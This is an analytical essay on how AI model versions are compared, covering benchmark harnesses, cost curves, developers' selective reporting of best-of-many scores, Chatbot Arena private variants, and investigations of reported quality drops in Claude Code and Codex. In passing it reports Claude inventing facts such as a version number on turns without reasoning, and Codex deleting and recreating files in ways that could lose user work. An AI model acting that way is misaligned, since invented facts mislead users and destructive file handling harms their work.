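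ARC Prize designed its standard harness as a minimal interface that favours no provider. It supplies everything a player needs to solve the games but leaves the model to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with that. The strongest argument for a fixed setup is that it limits the possible explanations for a difference in scores. If one company spent months building a scaffold for the test and another spent an afternoon, comparing their best results would partly measure how much engineering each company had done. A fixed setup also shows what happens if a customer changes the model's name in a program and leaves everything else alone.

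The strongest argument against using one setup for every model is that no setup treats all models alike. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a conversation and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so removing the reasoning after each move tests them in a condition they weren't trained for. A reader who took Sol's 7.8% as a measure of how well it could learn an unfamiliar game would have badly underestimated it. Giving each model its best setup instead measures what someone can get out of the model if they build around it properly.

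The disagreement is partly about whether a provider's memory features belong to the model or to the setup. For a researcher who wants to know what training did to the weights, they are part of the setup. For a customer, they come with the product without extra effort, so it makes little sense to leave them out of the comparison.

After OpenAI published its results for Sol, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet explained which setups he considers acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark, but rejects harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. By that rule, the provider adapter is acceptable and Schema probably isn't. He conceded that different settings for different providers could make a comparison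 unequal, but thought this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

His rule leaves a problem for comparisons between versions, because developers have every reason to find the best setup for a new model and little reason to do the same for the old one or a competitor's. The claim in The Decoder's headline, for example, is unreliable because it compares Sol's 38.3%, from OpenAI's own harness and the public games, with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, from the official harness and the semi-private games. The public games were easier for Sol, which scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the same harness. OpenAI later estimated that Sol would score about 30% with its preferred settings, which would put it level with Opus 5.

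ARC Prize has since decided to report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard and to label each result. This is the best remedy available, provided that the older model is also tested with both. If the same version scores higher with both harnesses, the dispute over fairness hardly matters. Otherwise, readers learn that the answer depends on the setup, which results from one harness alone would have hidden.

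### Score against cost

A version's best setup can also cost more. Suppose an old version scores 50% at $1 per task on low effort and 60% at $4 on high effort, while the new version scores 56% at $2 and 64% at $8.

| Cost per task | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | – |
| $2 | 55% (interpolated) | 56% |
| $4 | 60% | 60% (interpolated) |
| $8 | – | 64% |

At the high setting, the new version scores 4 points more than the old one. But it also costs twice as much per task, and at $4 per task the two versions score the same. (The interpolated scores assume that each doubling of cost adds the same number of points between two settings.) The new version is therefore no improvement for a customer who can spend only $4 per task, though a customer who can spend $8 gets a score that the old version did not reach at any setting.

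ARC Prize plots scores against cost on its leaderboard and joins each model's points at different effort settings. Comparing whole curves makes it harder to choose a flattering setting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals at 62 at the next setting down. On most of the benchmark graphs that OpenAI published for GPT-6.2, its models and Anthropic's had similar top scores, but OpenAI's reached any given score at a much lower price. OpenAI chose which graphs to show first, so they probably flatter its models, but a table of top scores would not have shown the price difference.

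The name of an effort setting doesn't reliably indicate how much a run will cost. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost almost twice as much with no reasoning as at maximum effort, presumably because it needed many more moves to make progress. The same name can also mean different amounts of reasoning in successive versions, and a provider can change the default setting, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. Even when both versions run on "medium", a tester should record the tokens, time and money each one used.

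## Tests run by the developer and tests run by others

The first scores for a new version usually come from the company that trained it. The developer can test unreleased versions and rerun old ones that customers can no longer use. It knows every setting, can afford many repeated runs, and can read the logs and the model's full reasoning. It also has a product to sell, and it decides which benchmarks, tasks and attempts to report and which older model to compare with the new one.

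OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how much the comparison can depend on those decisions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that several scores had changed within about a day.

| Test and model | First copy | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
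| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

Astra's mathematics score did not change, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. OpenAI said that it made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate, and that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% was about 4 answers out of 200 or 220 out of 10,000.

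The post also said that each score it reported was the highest achieved at any effort setting. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was the best of six results that averaged 98.3%.

Leaving out tasks gives a developer similar freedom, even when the reason is innocent, as it was when OpenAI skipped 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini. A model that scores 70% on the other 477 could score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500.

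### The best of 27

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants of a model, tests each one and publishes only the highest score. Each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁷, or about 47%.

If a developer publishes the highest of N independent scores, that score will overstate the true level on average. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one score is less than x standard errors above the true level. The probability that all N scores are is then Φ(x)^N, and the mean of this distribution is the average overstatement in standard errors.

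| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If the predecessor's score comes from a single test, the new version will appear to have gained about two standard errors without being any better.

The excess is smaller when all the variants take the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores together. If 20% of the results flip between any two variants on a 500-task benchmark, the standard error of their difference is 2 points. The standard error from each variant alone is 2/√2, or 1.4 points, so the best of 27 variants would score about 2.8 points too high. That is still as large as many improvements developers announce.

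Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer is partly worthwhile. If the true scores and the chance errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer of 27 will lead the average by about 28 points, with half of that lead due to quality and half to chance. Retesting the winner on new tasks removes the half due to chance.

### Private tests in the Chatbot Arena

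The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants in the Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Developers could test several variants at once and publish only the result they preferred. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models in the Arena.

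*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052 on the LMArena leaderboard, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. The gap was indeed ordinary noise, at about 1.1 standard errors. But if a developer can publish the higher of two noisy scores and drop the lower one, the published score is biased upward.

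The dispute over the size of the bias is easier to settle. Singh and colleagues state in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that 20 variants raised it by about 50. According to the table above, a 100-point boost from 10 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Each of the identical copies had a standard error of only about 11 points, so chance alone can't produce a boost that large. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate is plausible, since a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, which would make the best of 50 scores about 14 points too high.

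LMArena also argued that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If the score pools all votes equally, half the bias remains when there are as many new votes as were used to choose the variant. In the meantime, the developer can advertise the inflated score in its launch announcement. For developers that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

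Private testing can also help a developer train for the Arena, because each variant collects prompts from real visitors. Cohere's share of collected prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% with three variants instead of one. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, so the result doesn't show the same gain with human voters.

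The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. Its strongest argument was that the Arena helps developers find their best model, which also benefits users. Users benefit only if the developer releases the variant that earned the score.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta published an Arena score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that people could not download. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of 5 April, attributed the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap in rank exaggerates the gap in quality, since many models in the Arena have nearly equal scores.

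LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The version's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The rules had not specifically forbidden customised models (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*), and Meta had included "Experimental" in the name. LMArena then tightened its policy.

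Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. A set of results from different models doesn't describe any single version, so nobody can use it for comparison with a predecessor. Meta was also accused of training on test sets, which it denied, and the Arena result is not evidence that it did. Customers may learn little about the released model from a tuned chat variant's scores, even if those scores are genuine.

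### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's also involves two versions of a model. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3 and reported its score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that "with o3 in aggressive test-time compute settings" the company could get over 25%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. No other model had reached 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. The released model solved about 10% of the problems.

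A gap of 15 points is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI lists three possible reasons: a more powerful scaffold inside OpenAI, more computing power for each answer, and a different set of problems. OpenAI used an edition with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used one with 290.

The problem set probably can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger edition contained all 180 and o3 had failed all the other 110, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%. The remaining difference has to come from the version, the scaffold or the computing power.

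ARC Prize's reasoning tests provide independent evidence that the version had changed. The released o3 did significantly worse on them than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Computing power mattered too. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI said OpenAI had got its FrontierMath results with drastically longer reasoning time than users had. Nobody has published how many points each difference accounted for, and outsiders can't work this out because OpenAI never released the December version.

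The 25% figure was not false, because Chen stated the condition when he gave it. But it was a mistake to read it as a forecast of what customers would get, and it would be equally wrong to conclude that o3 lost 15 points of mathematical ability between December and April.

### How far apart the scores usually are

Maverick and o3 became famous because the gaps were large. A few projects have checked whether developers' scores are generally too high.

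Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared each model's published score on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, with the score from Epoch's own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
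| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI finds none of the differences statistically significant and concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But its significance test is not very sensitive, because it uses standard errors of 2 to 3 points. These largely reflect the choice of questions, a source of error that mostly cancels when the developer and Epoch AI use the same questions. Mistral had not published a score, so its figure comes from another tester. In six of the other seven comparisons, the developer reported a higher score than Epoch AI found. The average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, so any inflation on this benchmark is probably small.

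*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a larger comparison from the SPAR programme, found a bigger gap. Sam Donahue, a SPAR research fellow, matched 194 pairs of scores from a developer and an outsider who had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers (p = 0.29).

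The average gap of 5 points does not measure dishonesty, because a language model helped match the pairs, some pairs may have used different prompts, tools or scoring, and the project's own audit lists 27 problems with its method. The gaps are also skewed, so a few very large ones may account for much of the average. SPAR's *How We Built This* presents a 0.2-point gap as typical, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 5.0. The two comparisons could both be right if gaps are small on multiple-choice questions and larger on tests where the scaffold matters more.

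Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. They could compare 181 groups of results across organisations, and in 94 of these the results differed by more than their 5% threshold. In their broader count, only 7.2% of the combinations reported by several parties differed by that much, so the rate depends heavily on which results count as comparable. The threshold also doesn't account for differences due to chance.

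### Mixing the two kinds of score

Developers and outside testers can honestly get different scores for the same model, and mixing their scores can make an improvement look like a regression. When Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI suspected that the two tests used different settings but couldn't identify the differences, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. If a successor scored 5 points higher with either tester, comparing Anthropic's 65% for the old model with Epoch AI's 60% for the new one would show a 5-point drop.

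| | Developer's test | Outsider's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 55% |
| Invented successor | 70% | 60% |

Comparing the developer's 65% for the old version with the outsider's 60% for the new one gives a 5-point regression. If the old score is instead the outsider's 55% and the new one is the developer's 70%, the result is a 15-point improvement, three times what either tester measured.

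Developers often compare scores from different sources. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with openly published weights. Developers reran the competing models in one setup for only 8 of the reports, and copied scores from elsewhere for 22.

Comparing scores from a single developer is safer, but the developer may still change the test setup between versions. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), a page compiled by software, lists nine SWE-bench Verified scores that Anthropic published between October 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, Anthropic changed the scaffold, the prompt and the number of trials. The latest score rose from 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 81.42% for Opus 4.6, with a modified prompt and an average over 25 trials. Because the setup changed, a gain of half a point is too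 small to attribute to the new weights.

### What outside testers lack

An outsider's lower score can be less accurate than the developer's. Outsiders usually get access later, have less money for repeated runs and know less about how to prompt the model. The Decoder reports that Llama 4 Scout's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 36 to 43 after Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Maverick's score rose only from 49 to 50. The original grader had therefore distorted the comparison between the two models, even though the same outsider had tested both.

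Small samples make outsiders' results noisier, and a tester with something to sell may overinterpret the noise. LayerLens, which sells an evaluation service, ran one model twice on SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold and got 70.6% and 72.8%. Its *What a benchmark score actually measures* emphasises that the typical response time was 6.5 times longer in the second run. The slower responses may reflect a change in the service, but the 2.2-point difference in scores is no larger than Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of an unchanged model.

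Independent testers may also depend on the developers they check. OpenAI paid for the math benchmark FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, which it got only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI still can't share the problems with other testers without written consent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

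None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems, and Epoch AI published an embarrassing result despite the funding. But outsiders have to trust that the agreement was kept, and a competitor without the same access has reason to complain.

In some tests, the developer runs the model and an outside group grades the answers. OpenAI, for example, ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times and Epoch AI graded the answers, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. This lets the developer use its own setup while keeping the grading independent. But the developer could still submit only its best runs, and the outside group can't rule that out without knowing how many runs took place.

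### Making a developer's claim checkable

A developer can make its claim much easier to check without giving up its advantages. The most useful step is to rerun the previous version in the same setup as the new one and publish both versions' results for each task. Outsiders can then count the tasks that only one version passed, run a paired test, and recalculate the difference after removing broken or leaked tasks.

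They also need the exact version name, the prompt, the scaffold, the effort setting, and the token and time limits. Developers rarely supply even the basics in a usable form. Reuel and colleagues checked 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, looking for fields such as temperature and maximum answer length. None of these fields were filled in for the developers' results, and 16.6% were filled in for the outsiders'.

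Transcripts can reveal problems that settings and scores can't, such as a model looking up the answer or a grader rejecting correct work. The contests that LMArena released let readers see how the experimental Maverick had won its votes. If publishing transcripts would leak the tasks, a developer could show them to an outside auditor.

A developer should also disclose how many variants, settings and runs it tried. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can allow for luck having raised it by about two standard errors. If the developer changes a published score, it should say what changed in the test, as Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested to Forlini after the Astra launch.

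*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test models before release and publish the results at launch. If a company wants its model tested with its own scaffold, the auditor would also test it with a standard one and report both results. The auditors would ideally be nonprofits with several funders, so that no single funder could control them. The plan would address late access and selective reporting and, to some extent, weak elicitation.

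## User reports of decline: the Claude incidents of 2025 and 2026

Customers often suspect a decline before developers or outside testers measure one, because they use the model every day on real work. Anthropic's customers did so in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Both times the company's tests showed no problem at first, but its engineers later found faults. The customers were right that something had changed, though many were wrong about the cause.

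### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 17 September 2025) describes three faults in this serving stack, none involving the model's weights, that overlapped for about a week.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The share of misrouted requests then grew, peaking at 16% on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix took two more weeks to reach every platform.

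On 25 August, a misconfiguration of the TPU servers began to corrupt answers by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the text. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and syntax errors in code. The problem lasted three days for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and eight days for Sonnet 4.

A bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs, sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token. Before choosing a token, the software ranks the candidates and keeps only the most likely ones, and the bug disrupted that step. New code released that same week triggered the bug. A workaround had masked it since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as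 whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Users' reports contradicted each other because the faults affected some users much more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A Claude Code subscriber and a Vertex customer could therefore give conflicting but accurate reports about the same model on the same day.

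The router was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. If each message had instead had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 20 messages would have had a 97% chance of hitting the fault at least once. Stickiness concentrated the misrouted messages among fewer users, so some people had a whole bad session while others saw nothing unusual.

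### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic wrote that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

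The decline would have been hard to detect in average scores anyway. Suppose misrouting lowers accuracy on the affected requests by 10 points, a figure invented for illustration. With 16% of requests misrouted, the overall score falls by 1.6 points. If 20% of results flip between runs, a test needs about 6,100 tasks to detect that drop reliably, by the sample-size formula given earlier. In early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the drop would have been 0.08 points, and the test would have needed about 2.5 million tasks.

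But if engineers had known where to look, they could have run the same tasks on the misconfigured servers and the correct ones. The gap would have been the full 10 points, which takes only about 160 tasks to detect. A test whose requests never passed through the faulty router would have missed the problem no matter how many tasks it included. Anthropic's promise to run evaluations continuously on its production systems therefore matters more than adding tasks.

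Detailed user reports helped Anthropic isolate the bugs, and the company thanked users for them in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page. The 9 September entry said the routing error affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem, published eight days later, gave a peak of 16%, so someone who relied on the status page alone would have underestimated how many complaints could be genuine.

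### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 the faults lay in the scaffold and its settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In force | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
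| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. They did not affect developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. Willison (2026) concluded that the problems users reported were real but that the models themselves did not cause them.

Anthropic's tests had shown that the lower setting, medium effort, gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company decided that the trade was worth it. It announced the change in a dialog box inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, yet most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it more visible. The company reversed the decision in April.

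The caching fault was an oversight. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can later see why it made each edit. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of its reasons, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also made the system reprocess text it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes explains a separate complaint that usage limits were running out too fast.

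Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's staff missed this bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. A typical benchmark would not have caught it either, because the model works through each task without an hour's break. Heavy users were more exposed. Willison, for example, counted 11 idle sessions that he meant to return to.

The brevity instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

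That is modest evidence. Anthropic did not give the size of the evaluation or a margin of error, and when a tester runs many evaluations, one of them may well show a 3% drop by chance. The result was enough to justify deleting two sentences from a prompt, since deleting them had little downside, but it can't show how much the instruction contributed to the complaints. Customers were even less able to judge, because Anthropic introduced the instruction on the day it released Opus 4.7. Anyone who switched models that day got new weights and a new system prompt together.

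### Suspicions about the motive

Many users instead speculated that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude to cut costs or to free computing power for its larger model Mythos, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports. Anthropic denied both explanations and wrote in the postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

That is consistent with everything known about the weights, but less so with the lower default effort. Anthropic chose a setting that had done slightly worse in its own tests, and gave shorter waits and lower token use as its reasons. Lower token use also saves the company computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes other signs of a computing shortage, such as outages and tighter usage limits at peak hours. Outsiders can't establish the motive from this evidence, but what users saw can be explained without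 the rumoured secret weakening of the model.

Outside measurements in the press were less helpful than they looked. In the report that followed the postmortem, Nolan cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates. The article doesn't give the number of tasks or the dates compared. Nolan also cites the security firm Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those figures suggest that the three versions introduced vulnerabilities at about the same rate. They don't show a decline in March, since Opus 4.7 came out in mid-April.

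Some users thought the postmortem was incomplete. InfoQ (2026) quotes a complaint that changing the system prompt after publishing benchmark results "feels deceptive", because the results no longer apply to the product. Others had noticed that Claude Code passes work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this is visible only in the detailed logs. A user who thinks Opus has declined may therefore be judging Haiku's work.

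### One engineer's logs

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote on GitHub in early April that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Her post drew on benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an analysis that Claude wrote from one engineer's logs. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

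| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

The logs also contained a coded signature for each block of reasoning. Where the reasoning was still readable, its length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the signature, so the signatures could be used to estimate the length of blocks that Anthropic had hidden. The typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month.

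The analysis linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, which Anthropic rolled out in early March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that this change affected only the display. The estimates support him on the timing, since the reasoning had already become shorter before the rollout began. He named two other changes that could have shortened it. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason, a mode called adaptive thinking. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort.

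The engineer replied in the same thread that he had turned adaptive thinking off, set effort to maximum and still got poor results. He suspected that Anthropic was limiting reasoning for subscribers when its servers were busy. Another participant asked whether he had run the same prompts through a subscription and through the API, which would have tested his suspicion directly, but the thread contains no such comparison.

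Posting later as bcherny, Cherny reported on five transcripts from another user. Effort had been high throughout, so the default setting was not the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He said that adaptive thinking seemed to allot too little reasoning on some turns, and suggested switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts tried it and still saw similar failures.

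Five transcripts can't show how often a turn without reasoning goes right when a user picked them because they went wrong. Still, Cherny's finding points to a possible cause that is missing from the April postmortem. In the engineer's logs, most of the drop in files read per edit had happened by the week of 16 February, before the earliest change listed in the postmortem, which dates from 4 March.

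### What the logs can't separate

Other things besides Anthropic's settings changed between the periods. The baseline starts on 30 January, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so part of it probably describes an earlier version. The baseline is also short. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the last period. The number of files the model read per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the next week, before Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking.

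Laurenzo's workload also changed, although Claw Times quotes the engineer describing a "very consistent, high complexity work environment". Laurenzo ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. Agents also launched other agents to do research. If one agent reads the files and another edits them, the editing agent may appear to work on files it never read. Someone supervising ten sessions may also interrupt more hastily than someone watching two.

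Several of the most quoted figures are weaker than the table:

- A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The engineer built its list of phrases from incidents as they occurred, so the list fits the later period better than the earlier one.

- The analysis reports 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February. For February it lists 5,608 prompts from the user but only 1,498 requests. Nearly every prompt should cause at least one request, so the February count is almost certainly incomplete.

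- The analysis treats a wider spread between hours of the day as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning. Before the reasoning disappeared from view, the highest hourly median was 2.6 times the lowest, and afterwards it was 8.8 times. Leaving out two hours that had only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning brings the later figure back to 2.6.

The evidence still supports a large change in how Claude Code worked in one engineer's sessions, starting no later than mid-February. The best evidence that the cause was partly on Anthropic's side is that the estimated length of the reasoning fell by two thirds, which adding projects would not obviously cause. The engineer could have tested this further by restoring a few dozen old tasks to their starting point and running each one several times under both the old and the new settings.

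### Complaints without a large fault

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in autumn 2025, after launching GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. It assigned a group of engineers solely to propose and test explanations. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they found no single large problem that would explain a consistent decline.

OpenAI did find small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug in how the system restricted token choice made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The model sometimes deleted and recreated a file when an edit failed, which could lose work if the user interrupted it. Two stray newline characters in the encoding of requests had no effect, and neither prompt changes nor web search had caused a regression.

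People had also changed how they used Codex. They were connecting more external tools, and more of their sessions ran long enough to need compaction, which summarises older conversation. OpenAI's tests confirmed that quality fell with each compaction. Changes in usage can lower the average success rate even when the product stays the same. Suppose that Codex succeeds in 80% of sessions without compaction and 60% of those with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 20% to 40%, overall success falls from 76% to 72%. Users would correctly notice more failures, but going back to an older release would not reduce them.

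A developer's failure to find a fault is limited evidence that none exists, as Anthropic's first round of tests in 2025 showed. OpenAI searched more thoroughly. It ran evaluations on each type of hardware and across releases of the Codex program, traced individual complaints to the machine that had answered, and had its staff use the same setup as customers. It did not publish the sizes of its tests, so readers cannot rule out that they missed a decline of a point or two.

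### How much weight a complaint can bear

Complaints of decline are so common that their existence proves little. OpenAI's forum has threads such as *Codex is rapidly degrading* and, for a later model, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*. Chance alone produces many unhappy users. If a model succeeds at 80% of a user's tasks, it will fail at least five out of ten about 3% of the time. Among 100,000 people who each give it ten tasks a week, about 3,300 will have a week that bad even if the model hasn't changed, and they have more reason to post than everyone else.

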